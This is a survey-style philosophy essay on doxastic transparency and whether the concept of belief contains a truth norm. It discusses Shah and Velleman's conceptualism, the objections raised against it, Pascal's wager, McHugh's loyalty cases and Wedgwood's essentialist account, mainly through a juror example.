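The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett warns against reading transparency as a weak claim. Shah wrote that the question whether to believe that p is "settled by, and only by" answering the question whether p is true. This is much stronger than saying that truth is one of the things people consider, or the one they usually care about most. A course handout, *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), adds that Shah regards transparency as necessary to deliberation about whether to believe something, not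 as a quirk of human psychology.

Shah and Velleman argue that people can deliberate about what to believe, even though nobody can believe something just by choosing to. They take deliberation to be reasoning that aims at a result in accordance with the norms for results of that kind. Someone deliberating whether to believe that p normally reasons towards a judgment, the mental act of affirming that p, which results in the lasting state of belief. People can affirm things at will, as they do when they tell themselves stories, but an affirmation is a judgment only if its purpose is to get the answer right. Similarly, someone who stacks bricks without caring whether the result could shelter anyone isn't trying to build a house, but people can still deliberate about how to build one. Considering whether p is the only way to deliberate about a judgment, but it still counts as deliberation.

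### Asking whether one does believe something

The philosopher Richard Moran had already used the word "transparency" for a similar feature of a different question, "Do I believe that p?" That question is about a fact about me, whereas the juror's is about what to make of some testimony. Shah and Velleman point out that Moran's question can be about what I believed before I considered it or about what I believe when I answer it. They compare "Do you intend to vote?" Someone who has never thought about the election can make "yes" the true answer by deciding to vote if the question is about what she intends now, but not if it is about what she intended before anyone asked.

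The juror might wonder whether she already believed the neighbour before she started thinking about him. To find out, she can ask herself whether the defendant was at home and notice her first answer, but she must not reason about the question, because reasoning might change the belief she is trying to discover. If she wants to know whether she believes the neighbour now, she can reason about where the defendant was and so form a belief she is aware of.

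Neither method is certain to work. Shah and Velleman describe someone who reasons that a plane will not crash but finds that he still believes it will. They say he has settled whether to believe that the plane will crash but has not got rid of the belief, and they call this a failure of rationality. The juror could fail in the same way, by judging that the neighbour was lying but continuing to believe him.

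Moran himself does not keep the two questions entirely separate. In a passage that Shah (2006) quotes in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Moran says that the "practical question" whether to believe something must be treated as a question about the thing believed. But the argument for conceptualism relies only on what happens when people ask what to believe, so it could succeed even if people often failed to find out what they do believe.

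### Reasons to make oneself believe

*Does Truth Govern Belief?* (2005), an earlier post on the same blog, offers a counterexample to transparency. Apu, a shopkeeper, has an illness that will make him violently attack anyone he believes to be a thief. Some food is missing, and he begins to suspect a boy called Nelson. Apu has brain implants, so he presses a blue button that makes him believe Nelson is innocent and forget pressing it. He seems to have asked himself what to believe and answered on moral grounds, while suspecting that what he chose to believe was false.

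Shah answers that Apu's deliberation ended in an action, and that the implants then produced the belief. In Shah's sense, someone deliberates whether to believe that p only if they intend to arrive at a belief just by answering the question they are asking. Apu cannot come to believe that Nelson is innocent just by answering whether it would be safer to believe it. Shah treats Pascal's wager the same way. Someone convinced that believing in God would benefit them may go to mass in the hope of acquiring the belief, but they are not thereby convinced that God exists.

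In *Inquiry and Deliberation*, the blogger objects that this reply makes transparency true by definition. He imagines someone who is offered a million dollars to believe that the Earth is flat, and who can take a pill that produces the belief. If she weighs up the offer and takes the pill, he thinks, she has surely deliberated about what to believe. He thinks it is arbitrary to deny this on the grounds that she needed the pill to carry out her decision. He compares her to someone who decides to give to charity, who has deliberated about giving even though she still has to hand over the money.

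This complaint has some force against Shah's further claim that nobody ever has a practical reason to believe anything. In his reply to the earlier post, he conceded that he had inferred this too quickly from transparency in his 2003 paper, though he offered a new argument for it. The complaint has less force against his argument about the concept of belief. Whatever we decide to call deliberation, people often ask whether to believe something and find that they can settle the matter only by asking whether it is true. Shah's experience with the train is an example, and pills and implants do not explain it away.

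### The teleologist's dilemma

An obvious explanation of transparency is that beliefs, by their nature, respond to evidence. Velleman once defined belief as acceptance that is regulated for truth, and this definition might seem enough to explain why the juror should look at the evidence if she wants to end up with a belief. Shah's objection is known as the teleologist's dilemma, a teleologist being someone who explains belief by its aim. It concerns how strictly evidence must control a state for that state to be a belief.

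If evidence must control a belief completely, the juror has a reason to ignore her wishes, since a state they had influenced would not be a belief. But suppose the defendant's mother is sure he is innocent because she cannot bear the alternative. On this view, she has no belief about his innocence, so it makes no sense to criticise her for believing in it out of love. People often criticise one another for believing things out of hope or prejudice, and Shah thinks an account of belief has to allow for this.

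Suppose instead that evidence only has to partly control a belief. Then the mother does believe that her son is innocent. But the juror could also form a belief about the alibi by giving some weight to the evidence and some to her wish to acquit, since the result would still respond to evidence well enough to be a belief. So partial regulation does not explain why she must disregard her wish altogether.

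The 2011 handout considers some ways out of the dilemma. One is that evidence is supposed to control belief completely, and wishful thinking occurs when something malfunctions. But it is not very plausible that wishes influence belief only through malfunction. Another is that evidence controls belief completely during deliberation and only partly at other times. The handout calls this poorly motivated, and it also seems false. While the juror is deliberating, her liking for the neighbour may make her overestimate how well he could see the door, though she can't openly treat her liking for him as a reason to believe him.

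Shah's own explanation begins with the fact that anyone who asks whether to believe something is using the concept of belief. If that concept contains the truth norm, the juror who asks whether to believe the alibi already thinks of believing it as correct if and only if the alibi is true, so she is committed to considering whether it is true. The mother never asked whether to believe that her son was innocent. Her belief formed without her using the concept or applying the truth norm, so nothing prevented her love from influencing it.

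The argument can be set out in steps:

1. When someone deliberates whether to believe that p, she can treat only what bears on whether p as relevant.
2. Wishes and other influences that have nothing to do with evidence nevertheless affect some beliefs.
3. If evidence had to control belief completely, the beliefs in step 2 would be impossible.
4. If evidence need only control belief partly, this control does not explain step 1.
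5. So the fact that belief is regulated for truth cannot explain step 1 and also allow for step 2.
6. If the concept of belief contains the truth norm, people must apply the norm when they deliberate about what to believe, but not when they form beliefs without using the concept. This explains step 1 and allows for step 2.
7. So, unless there is a better explanation, the concept of belief contains the truth norm.

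The last step depends on how good the rival explanations are. For example, people who deliberate may simply want a true belief or adopt the aim of forming one. Some philosophers accept everything Shah says about the juror's reasoning and give an explanation of this kind.

The handout raises a problem for using the truth norm to explain what the juror does, which is that knowing what would be correct does not always settle what to do. A chess player may know that a particular bishop move would be correct and still wonder whether to make it, since other moves would be correct too. Shah and Velleman admit that the truth norm forbids false beliefs but only permits true ones, so nobody has to believe every truth. They add that someone who deliberates whether to believe that p is committed to believing it if doing so would be correct. This is plausible for the juror, who has to reach a verdict.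 But her commitment seems to come from trying to make up her mind, in which case the concept of belief does not explain transparency by itself.

Another worry is that the juror cannot be following a norm if she could not do otherwise. But Shah and Velleman claim only that she cannot apply the truth norm to a possible belief while trying solely to make the belief satisfy some competing norm. She can still add a norm of caution and refuse to believe the neighbour until she has very good evidence. She can also break the truth norm, though not while openly aiming to do so, if she stops looking too soon, lets her sympathies mislead her, or fails to believe what she has judged to be true.

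Shah and Velleman argue that the concept of belief includes a norm of truth rather than a norm of good reasoning. A norm of good reasoning would avoid relying on the idea of truth, which is philosophically difficult, but they reply that good reasoning differs from subject to subject. A mathematician proves a theorem, a doctor relies on a test, and a juror considers what a witness could have seen from his window. If the concept of belief required each of them to use the methods appropriate to their subject, there would be many concepts of belief instead of one. The methods are alike in that each is a way of finding out the truth about its subject, so a norm that covered them all would again be a norm of truth.

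### What calling a state a belief adds

On Shah and Velleman's account, classifying a state as a belief means both describing it as an acceptance that is regulated for truth to at least some extent and applying the truth norm to it. The norm does not follow from the description.

In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) contrasts a liquid that is boiling, which depends on physical facts alone, with a footballer who is offside, which depends partly on the rules of football. Schnurr wants to treat belief like boiling, and rejects both the view that norms are part of the nature of belief and the view that they are part of the concept. Shah and Velleman's view fits neither comparison. They think that whether a state is an acceptance and whether it responds to evidence are matters of fact, like boiling. Someone who calls the state a belief applies the truth norm to it, but the norm is not a further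 fact about the state in the way that being offside is a fact about the footballer.

They say this because they are expressivists about correctness. An expressivist about morality holds that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude, such as acceptance of a norm against stealing, rather than describing stealing. Shah and Velleman likewise think that applying the truth norm to a state consists in accepting the norm for that state. When the juror applies it to her own thought, she becomes disposed to keep the thought if it is true and drop it if it is false. When she applies it to someone else's thought, she becomes disposed to approve or disapprove of it, and perhaps to offer criticism or advice.

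Their main example is a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some opportunities for evidence to refute it, so it may be regulated for truth to some extent. It also motivates him to work harder. Shah and Velleman think that no fact about his mind need settle whether the view is a belief or only a useful fantasy. He has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth. If he does, he commits himself to giving it up if the colleague turns out to be friendly. If he treats it as a fantasy, it can go on motivating him without being a mistake.

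The example is less decisive than Shah and Velleman suggest. Sometimes there is also no definite answer to whether someone is bald, but calling him bald doesn't apply a norm to him. The concept of belief might be just as vague and still be purely descriptive. Shah and Velleman could reply that the philosopher's decision, unlike a decision to call someone bald, changes how he should treat the thought from then on. But a person can change how he treats a thought without the word "belief" expressing a norm. They acknowledge that a full defence of expressivism would need arguments from ethical theory that they do not give.

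The choice between treating a thought as a belief and treating it as a hypothesis gives Shah and Velleman better support. Suppose the juror already accepts the alibi but could still check it against the telephone records, treating it as a hypothesis while she does so. The harm a wrong verdict would do gives her a reason to keep checking, though it is no evidence about where the defendant was. They think practical reasons can bear on this choice without violating transparency, because the juror is now asking which standard to apply to an acceptance she already has, and no longer simply whether to believe the alibi.

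A thinker is not completely free to classify her own state as a hypothesis, because others may not accept the classification. Shah and Velleman describe a man who says he is only assuming the worst about his medical tests, to prepare himself, but who shows no interest in getting the results. His friends may begin to suspect that he really believes the news will be bad. People can excuse a false hypothesis if its owner is still testing it, but this man is not testing his.

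The account can look circular, because people who classify a state as a belief by applying a norm to it must presumably believe that the state exists. Shah and Velleman reply that people need only accept that it exists. For example, someone can tease a friend by pretending that the friend believes in ghosts, and so attribute a belief to him without believing the attribution. Shah and Velleman explain acceptance without mentioning norms, so their explanation of belief does not rely on the concept of belief.

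Shah and Velleman conclude that believing something is "a property and more". Psychologists who study how beliefs form can study truth-regulated acceptance, which is a real state, and ignore the norm. According to the handout, it is unclear whether Shah and Velleman think a state could be a truth-regulated acceptance and still fail to be a belief. If applying the norm does not describe a fact, two people could agree about everything in the philosopher's mind but disagree about whether to call his view of his colleague a belief. It would be misleading to ask which of them had described it correctly.

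### Believers who cannot deliberate

Several philosophers, including Moran, have said that believing something involves a commitment to its truth. Shah and Velleman find this unclear. If making a commitment means performing a mental act, it sounds more like judging than believing. If it means accepting the truth norm for one's own state, then toddlers and animals have no beliefs, because they lack the concepts needed to accept a norm. Shah and Velleman require the commitment for thinking of a state as a belief, not for having one, so they can count toddlers as unwitting believers.

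They claim that a child needs many beliefs before she can have the concept of belief. This claim comes from their reply to the objection that doxastic deliberation would need its own conclusion as a premise. They say that anyone who deliberates whether to believe that p must rely on some method of finding out whether p and regard it as likely to lead to the truth, so she already has beliefs about her methods. She could not have reached all of these by deliberating, since each deliberation would have required earlier beliefs. Having the concept of belief also requires beliefs of this kind.

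This argument shows that nobody's first beliefs come from deliberation, but not quite that people have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. Davidson could agree that the concept requires many beliefs and say that a child acquires the concept and the beliefs together. To rule this out, one needs a separate reason to think that a creature can have beliefs without the concept. The way toddlers and chimpanzees search for things provides such a reason.

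In a footnote, Shah and Velleman say that deliberation need not begin with the words "Should I believe this?" Someone can start by asking whether p and still be deliberating whether to believe it, provided that she is trying to make up her mind and not just idly wondering. They then ask a harder question for their own view, which is whether someone could deliberate without having the concept of belief at all. They answer cautiously that the concept need not be in the foreground of her thoughts, but if she is aiming to form an acceptance that will be true, she must think of that acceptance as regulated for truth and as a success if it is true. If she applies no conflicting standard to it, this may be enough for her to think of it as a belief "in effect if not in name".

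So someone can have the concept without having the word, but they must be able to think about a state that they are going to be in. Much successful inquiry does not seem to involve such thinking. The toddler who searches for her rabbit wants the rabbit and tries to find out where it is, and she can do this without aiming to form a true acceptance. So can a chimpanzee that is trying to find food and changes its choice after seeing that a stone could have made the rattle.

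Shah and Velleman could relax their requirement and count the toddler and the chimpanzee as deliberating too, but this would weaken their argument. The truth norm is supposed to explain why people who ask about belief end up asking about the world. A creature that only ever asks about the world makes no such shift for the norm to explain. The toddler, for example, is already attending to where the rabbit is.

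According to conceptualism, only those who have the concept of belief can be guided by the truth norm, but the norm also applies to the beliefs of those who lack the concept. Suppose the toddler's father sees her lift the cushion and says, "She believes the rabbit is under there." He applies the truth norm to her state by calling it a belief, so he regards it as incorrect if the rabbit is behind the sofa. The norm plays a part in his thinking about her belief but not in her search.

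It is not unfair of the father to correct her. Shah and Velleman think that, out of respect for other people's ability to reason, we should generally hold them to the norms they hold themselves to. The toddler does not hold herself to any norm of belief, but her acceptance responds to evidence as if she did. If she had been pretending that the cushion was a boat, the fact that it wasn't one would have made no difference, and her father would have had no grounds for correcting her.

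For an expressivist, it is difficult to separate a norm really applying to the toddler's belief from her father just assessing the belief by that norm. When the father says that her belief is incorrect, he means that the rabbit isn't where she thinks it is, and he isn't talking about his own attitudes. He can even say that it would have been incorrect if nobody had been there to assess it, because he can apply the norm to an imagined toddler as easily as to a real one. But if someone asks him why the norm applies to toddlers at all, he can only answer that her acceptance responds to evidence and that he is willing to hold such acceptances to the standard of truth. If people knew everything about how toddlers search but never called any of their beliefs incorrect, they would not have missed a fact about toddlers.

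Shah later gave up this answer. According to the handout, by 2011 he held that there are facts about correctness, and in a paper with Matt Evans he argued that expressivism is incompatible with the claim that truth is, as a matter of concept, the standard of correctness for belief. On this realist reading, if the toddler believes that the rabbit is under the cushion, her belief is incorrect whatever anyone's attitudes are. She is then subject to the norm even though it cannot guide her. But this reading makes it harder to say that she has a belief just because she has an acceptance that responds to evidence. One would also have to show that her acceptance is subject to the truth norm. Transparency cannot show this, because it is a feature of how people reason when they already have the concept of belief.

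## Other explanations of why deciding what to believe turns on truth

Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief contains the truth norm because they think this best explains transparency. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, thinks that they and their rivals both mistakenly assume that someone deliberating about what to believe turns her attention to truth because she understands the concept of belief. He used to assume this himself.

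He begins by restating what needs explaining. People who ask whether to believe something can easily think about matters other than its truth. They can ask whether the belief would be unpleasant, and can even conclude that they would be better off believing in life after death, but they cannot come to believe in it just by reaching that conclusion. The considerations that lead to a belief need not be good evidence, since someone may take a crucifix-shaped pattern on a piece of toast as a sign that God exists. So transparency, on his version, is the fact that a person can consciously decide whether to believe that p, in a way that leads directly to a belief, only on the basis of considerations she takes to be relevant to whether p.

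This leaves room for wishes to influence belief unnoticed. Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, cites psychological studies in which people had an incentive to reach a particular conclusion. They were more likely to reach it because they spent longer on the evidence for it and searched their memories longer for supporting examples. The incentive changed how they looked for evidence, but they did not consciously treat it as a reason for belief.

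### Asking only whether p

Suppose the juror asks only "Was the defendant at home?" and never whether to believe the alibi. She can still consciously settle the question only by considerations she thinks bear on where he was, and her liking for the neighbour may still bias her without her noticing. Steglich-Petersen argues that because the restrictions on the two questions are so similar, they probably have the same explanation. The concept of belief cannot explain both, because the question about the defendant does not involve that concept.

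His own explanation is the general principle that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that it will not further that aim. If a man says that he rolls over in bed twice every morning for his health, and adds that he knows this does nothing for it, we doubt one of the two claims. When people try to decide whether p, they aim to get the answer right. The juror knows that her affection for the neighbour has no bearing on where the defendant was, so she cannot rely on it in pursuing that aim. If it sways her without her noticing, she has not broken the principle.

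This explains how she answers the question about the defendant, but not why asking what to believe should lead her to that question. She might reason that she wants a belief and that only evidence will give her one. But Shah says that people do not go through any such step. Steglich-Petersen agrees that the shift is usually immediate, and suggests that in ordinary cases there is no shift at all, because "What should I believe?" is just another way of asking what is true. He imagines Bob, who reads one forecast that says it is sunny on the Costa Brava and another that says it is cloudy. When Bob wonders aloud what to believe and checks which forecaster is more reliable, he is wondering about the weather. On another occasion Bob, troubled by the thought of death, asks himself whether it might be good to adopt a belief in an afterlife despite the lack of evidence. This time he is asking about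 a belief, but he does not immediately turn to whether there is an afterlife.

Shah and Velleman give an example that seems to support their view. When a president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, they say, the natural response is to ask "Should I believe that?" and not "Is Iraq harbouring them?" Steglich-Petersen replies that the first question may just mean the second, or may be about whether to trust the president. The juror's question about the neighbour could also be about trust.

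Steglich-Petersen's reading of the forecast case is convincing, but it is less clear that every immediate case works the same way. Someone may notice that she has always believed her brother to be honest, ask herself whether she should go on believing it, and at once start thinking about whether he is honest. She seems to be asking about her own belief. Steglich-Petersen could say that she too is only asking about her brother, but then it is hard to imagine what would count as a counterexample. He does not need to show that every immediate case works this way, however. If people who ask only about the world face the same restriction, the concept of belief explains at most why some people start from a different question.

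On Steglich-Petersen's explanation, the strict concern with truth comes from trying to settle a question, so belief itself need not have a strict aim. He still thinks that belief aims at truth, but the aim can be weak enough to allow for all the beliefs that wishes and biases help to form. He leaves open exactly how weak it is.

### May and must

Another objection is that even if the juror applies a truth norm, the norm could not settle what she believes. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief*, argue that the only plausible norm says that one may believe that p if and only if p is true. As Shah and Velleman agree, it cannot require people to believe every truth, such as the number of blades of grass on every private lawn in London. Now suppose the juror concludes that the defendant was at home. The norm permits her to believe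 this but does not require her to, and she might think that believing it would be painful or disloyal. The norm therefore leaves her to decide whether to believe it, whereas transparency implies that nothing is left to decide. The norm comes closer to explaining transparency when she concludes that he was out, because it then forbids her to believe the alibi.

The norm only permits believing that p when p is true, but Shah and Velleman can answer that a deliberator is already committed to believing that p if that would be correct. Merely aiming to comply with the norm would not commit her to this, because someone who does not believe a true alibi also complies. But they also say that her reasoning aims to answer correctly whether p, and so to affirm that p if p is true and not otherwise. A juror with that aim who concludes that the defendant was at home does not then have to decide whether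 to believe it.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof consider a reply of this kind and think that anyone who gives it concedes their point. If the juror aims only to end up with some belief or other, considerations of harm or disloyalty could still rule out a belief that the norm permits. If deliberation by its nature excludes such considerations, then its nature explains transparency and the norm isn't needed to explain it.

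They are right that the norm does not take the juror from "may" to "must". But it might still explain why she asks about truth. Someone deciding whether to imagine that p also wants to reach a result, yet she does not ask whether p. A conceptualist can say that the juror learns from the norm what getting a belief right consists in. But she might learn the same thing from a plain description of belief. To believe that the defendant was at home is to treat the question of where he was as settled, whereas to imagine him at home is not. If the juror knows this, she knows which question to ask.

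Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof suggest that it may just be a psychological fact that people endorse the standard that correct beliefs are true ones. They deny that this is a normative account, because a thing can meet or fail a standard, as a spanner can meet or fail the guidelines for a good spanner, without anyone being under an obligation. But Shah and Velleman, as expressivists, don't think that the juror detects an obligation either. So the two accounts of what happens in her mind are closer than they look, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the endorsement is part of the concept of belief.

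A conceptualist could also say that someone who has concluded that p makes a mistake if she withholds belief. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply with an example from the philosopher Jane Friedman, of someone who withholds belief about Middle East politics because she thinks it morally corrupt to have any beliefs on the subject. If people can withhold belief for reasons like this, the conceptualist needs a further norm to rule out withholding, and the norm of truth does not provide one.

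### Accepting a norm and following it

People often break norms they accept. McHugh (2013), in *Normativism and doxastic deliberation*, argues that there is a gap between accepting the truth norm and being motivated to follow it, so accepting it could not guarantee that only truth moves a deliberator. Toribio (2013), in *Is There an 'Ought' in Belief?*, illustrates the problem with assertion. Even if the concept of assertion includes a norm to assert only what is true, people can knowingly assert falsehoods. Wald describes someone who hates a friend's new haircut and is convinced that no reason could justify a lie. Out of weakness of will, he may still tell the friend that it looks good. But nobody, however weak-willed, can openly conclude that an alibi is false and still believe it because believing it would be pleasant.

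To close the gap, a conceptualist could appeal to motivational internalism, the view that accepting a norm necessarily brings some motivation to follow it. But this motivation would have to exclude all other motives, since even the man with the friend may have some motivation to tell the truth. McHugh argues that the versions of internalism strong enough to do this are false. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof think he blames the wrong part of the explanation. They find it plausible that someone who accepts only one norm about an activity is moved only by that norm when she deliberates about it. In their view, this principle may be true and still not help, because a norm that merely permits a belief doesn't require it, so accepting the norm need not motivate her to form the belief.

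Toribio considers a more modest version, on which accepting the norm motivates people only insofar as they are rational. Shah and Velleman might want this qualification because of their own example of the man who judges that his plane is safe but still believes that it will crash. But then a concern for rational belief, not just for belief, directs the juror to the truth, and whether a belief is rational may depend on norms besides truth.

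Steglich-Petersen has a simpler reason for doubt. Some philosophers deny that truth is all that matters in deciding what to believe. They understand the concept of belief as well as their opponents do, yet presumably they are no better at believing things for money. A conceptualist could say that they accept the truth norm without realising it. That is possible, but the inability to believe things for money does not vary with what people say about the norm, so it gives us no reason to think that accepting the norm causes it.

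### A strict aim for deliberation

In the teleologist's dilemma, one degree of control by evidence has to fit both the juror's deliberation and the mother's loving belief in her son's innocence. But the juror's attention to truth need not be as loose as the regulation of beliefs in general. Steglich-Petersen argued in earlier work that someone deliberating about what to believe necessarily aims at truth and, as far as she is aware, lets nothing else guide her. Other processes could still form beliefs much more loosely. If the mother deliberated about whether her son was innocent, she too would have to find something that looked to her like evidence, however poor.

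Toribio reaches a similar conclusion by treating judging as a mental act. To judge is to try to do something, and nobody can try to do something while taking herself to be doing it defectively. A successful judgment is a true one, so the juror cannot take herself to be making a judgment while ignoring whether it is true. Toribio adds that what people experience when they deliberate probably has more to do with deliberating than with the beliefs that result. *Transparency belongs to action, not to belief* uses this point to argue against Shah and Velleman that if transparency occurs only in deliberation, it is a feature of something people do, and a theory of belief does not have to explain it.

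Shah objects that such explanations bring back the step from wanting a belief to considering the truth, which he says people do not go through. Toribio answers that the causal steps behind a thought need not be conscious, so the shift can feel immediate even if it is not. Steglich-Petersen's later proposal avoids the problem, because a juror who asks about the defendant from the start has no such step to take.

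Neither proposal quite explains why truth alone should count. People can usually pursue two aims at once. Someone driving to a hospital may choose the prettier of two equally quick roads while still trying to get there. Similarly, a juror trying to get it right might let comfort decide between two conclusions that served this aim equally well. Owens notes that people can normally weigh one aim against another, and he takes the apparent impossibility of doing so with truth as evidence that belief does not literally aim at it. *Explaining doxastic transparency* (2018) responds to the difficulties with both aims and norms by appealing to a biological function of the mechanisms that produce beliefs, which may explain why weighing is impossible, if it is.

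### Wagers, even odds and loyal friends

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose little if he does not. As Wald points out, Pascal told readers who accepted the argument to go to church and take communion, which might change their view of the evidence. This seems to show that a practical reason cannot lead directly to belief, however large the reward.

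McHugh, in *The Illusion of Exclusivity*, offers another explanation of why Pascal's argument may fail to produce belief. Someone who feels the need for the argument regards the evidence for God as insufficient, and that may be what stops her from believing. His own example involves no reward. If you have studied the weather reports and think there is a 0.6 probability of rain today, you can believe that it will probably rain, but you cannot simply believe that it will rain. McHugh uses "demandingness" to mean that people cannot form an outright belief through deliberation unless they regard the evidence as sufficient, and better than even odds are not enough. By contrast, a quiz contestant would happily guess that it will rain.

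Evenly balanced evidence is a harder version of the same case. In *Belief and the Right Kind of Reason* (2013), Engel, who defends the truth norm, contrasts it with a choice between equally good actions. Buridan's ass, standing between two equally good piles of hay, ought to pick one at random, but someone with equal evidence on both sides of a question ought to suspend judgment. Offering the ass a carrot for going left would give it a good reason to go left, whereas a reward for believing one answer does not help the person with balanced evidence believe it. But this would be true even if practical reasons could sometimes influence belief directly, because her evidence for either answer is insufficient.

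The norm and the aim both leave demandingness partly unexplained. In the weather example, all the considerations concern whether it will rain, and on balance they favour rain. A norm that permits only true beliefs does not determine how much risk of error is too much, and if one has to answer, guessing that it will rain is the best way to be right. McHugh suggests that evidence is sufficient only if one would not easily have had it if the proposition were false, and he connects this with knowledge. *Belief Without Evidence* (2005), from the same blog as the criticism of Shah, proposes that philosophers should explain a similar fact instead of transparency: when people attend to one of their beliefs, they must believe that they have adequate evidence for it.

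To find out whether practical reasons can ever count directly, we need cases in which the evidence is sufficient for belief but does not compel it. McHugh offers several. In one, seemingly independent witnesses say that your friend has done something terrible. They could all be lying or mistaken, but that is far-fetched. You cannot clear-headedly believe that he is innocent, but McHugh thinks you can refuse to believe that he is guilty, and do so because believing it would damage the friendship. In another case, you have to pay in a cheque by the end of the week. You have been to the bank on Saturdays before, but because so much depends on paying in the cheque on time, you withhold belief about whether the bank will be open this Saturday.

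He also describes cases in which a practical reason favours believing. A tennis player who is much better than her opponent knows that upsets happen, but puts the possibility aside because confidence will help her win. A car salesman with good evidence that a car is reliable believes that it is, partly because he will then sell it more convincingly. McHugh is rightly more cautious about these examples, since it is hard to tell whether the salesman believes for the sake of the sale or just stops thinking about what might be wrong with the car.

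One reply is that you do believe your friend is guilty and merely refuse to act on it. McHugh answers that your objection is to believing it. Another reply is that high stakes raise the amount of evidence you need, so you withhold belief because the evidence falls short. This describes the bank case naturally, but not the case of the friend, whose guilt you would refuse to believe out of loyalty rather than caution. Defenders of transparency can also deny that evidence ever allows belief without compelling it. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Aims and Exclusivity*, defends the view that only considerations related to truth can be a deliberator's reasons for belief, and concludes that Owens's objection about weighing still stands.

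Shah and Velleman could accept the bank case, since they allow practical reasons to bear on whether to keep treating something as a hypothesis. The loyal friend is harder for them, because he may have no intention of investigating further. If McHugh is right about him, considerations about whether p do not always settle whether to believe that p, so transparency as Shah states it is false.

That result would hurt Shah's argument, but it would also weaken the objection from permission. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof complain that a norm that merely permits true beliefs allows loyalty to matter, and McHugh's cases suggest that loyalty sometimes does matter. The cases differ, because their juror has already concluded that p, whereas McHugh's loyal friend does not reach a conclusion. Still, a conceptualist who claimed only that people cannot deliberately believe what they take to be false would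 have less to explain, and the permissive norm would be better suited to explaining it. But the aim of getting the answer right would also be better suited to explaining it, and that aim does not require the concept of belief.

### A counterpart without the concept

A creature that lacks the concept of belief might have something like transparency just by asking whether p. The best candidate is a talkative three-year-old who wants to know whether her ball is under the bed. She hopes it is, but she doesn't treat her hope as an answer, and gets down to look. In a game, she might declare that the ball is under the bed because that makes a better story. She can treat the two cases differently without thinking of one as belief and the other as pretence, because she is trying to find the ball only in the first.

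Shah and Velleman would ask whether the child is making up her mind or only idly wondering. Her behaviour shows that she is making up her mind, since she searches until she has an answer and then acts on it. It is less obvious that she meets Steglich-Petersen's conditions. His principle concerns people who are aware that a consideration will not help them get the answer right, so the child must in some way recognise that hoping the ball is there has nothing to do with where it is. That thought is about the ball and her hope, and she can have it without knowing that she could believe something false. If she were merely built so that evidence changed her beliefs and hopes did not, her beliefs would be regulated for truth. But she would have no counterpart of transparency, because transparency concerns what a deliberator takes to be relevant.

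Chimpanzees are harder to judge. If a chimpanzee changes its choice after seeing that a stone could have made the rattle, it has apparently stopped treating the noise as a sign of food. An experimenter might try to test whether it also disregards its wishes by putting a larger portion in the left box whenever that box holds the food. But if the chimpanzee then chose the left box more often, it might only be betting on a bigger prize, without being any more confident that the food was there.

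The truth norm is about beliefs, and the child's aim is to find out about a ball, so her concern with truth does not show that the norm guides her. If Steglich-Petersen is right, however, she does not need the norm to attend only to where the ball is. Without the concept of belief, she also cannot ask whether she would be happier believing that the ball was under the bed, or consider Pascal's wager, because both require thinking about beliefs.

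## The essentialist account of the truth norm

Essentialists hold that the truth norm applies to a three-year-old's belief about where her ball is, even if she never thinks of the norm. Ralph Wedgwood set out this view in "The Aim of Belief" (2002) and in his book *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). He reads the slogan that belief aims at truth as a statement of the truth norm, and says that beliefs do not literally aim at anything. In his view, a state is a belief partly because it falls under this norm, so the norm covers believers who have never thought about belief.

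Wedgwood also uses the norm to explain what makes beliefs rational. McHugh and Whiting report that he takes truth to be the fundamental norm and derives norms of rationality and knowledge from it. *Epistemic Teleology* explores a version of this idea, on which the principles of rational belief rest on a kind of value that people achieve by believing what is true. The juror, for instance, cannot check directly what the defendant did that evening. She has only the testimony and the photographs, so she should go by them if she is to believe what is true. Her belief can still be rational but incorrect, if the neighbour is an expert liar, or correct but irrational, if she believes him on a whim and he happens to be right. Still, on this account, following good evidence is rational because it tends to lead to true beliefs.

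### The comparison with chess

Wedgwood compares the truth norm to the rules of chess. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rules make chess the game it is and bind anyone who plays it. If nobody could assess an act as legal or illegal under those rules, it would not be a chess move. Likewise, if nobody could assess a state as correct when true and incorrect when false, it would not be a belief.

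The comparison with chess needs some care, because a player can go wrong in two ways. Wilkinson (2014) contrasts leaving one's queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, which is a bad move, with moving a bishop like a rook, which is not a chess move at all. A false belief doesn't fit either case well. It differs from the illegal move because it is still a belief, and from the bad move because the standard it fails is supposed to help make it a belief. Wedgwood can answer that being subject to the rules is what matters, and that a player is still subject to them after an illegal move, which is why her opponent can make her take it back.

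A more serious difference is that chess players usually know the rules. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, observes that someone who doesn't know them, or blatantly ignores them, isn't playing chess. A toddler who pushes a bishop across the board has not made an illegal move. If the truth norm worked the same way, she would have no beliefs, since she doesn't know that norm either. Schnurr notes that the other usual models for this kind of view, such as tennis serves and promises, are also practices that people created, and doubts that belief is like them.

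Citizenship, another of the encyclopedia's examples, is a better model for the toddler. Part of being a citizen is having certain rights and duties, and a newborn can be a citizen without knowing about them. However, the newborn's citizenship depends on adults who make and understand the law. An essentialist has to say that a chimpanzee's false belief would be incorrect even if people had never existed. Chess and citizenship show that norms can help make something what it is, but in both cases somebody upholds the norms.

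### Telling belief apart from other acceptances

Essentialists therefore need an argument that does not rest on the comparison. The best known concerns individuation, meaning what distinguishes one type of state from others:

1. Believing, assuming and imagining are all ways of accepting a proposition, and only belief is correct if and only if its content is true.
2. Nothing else separates belief from the other acceptances.
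3. If a single feature separates a type of state from all others, states of that type have the feature essentially.
4. So it is essential to belief that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true.

The reason for the third step is that without the feature, nothing would make a mental state a belief instead of an assumption or an imagining.

Owens used guesses to argue against defining belief by its aim, and they are also a problem for the first step. An essentialist might say that belief is subject to a further norm, such as one of knowledge or evidence, that does not apply to guesses. That may be right, but then the truth norm alone does not distinguish belief from guessing.

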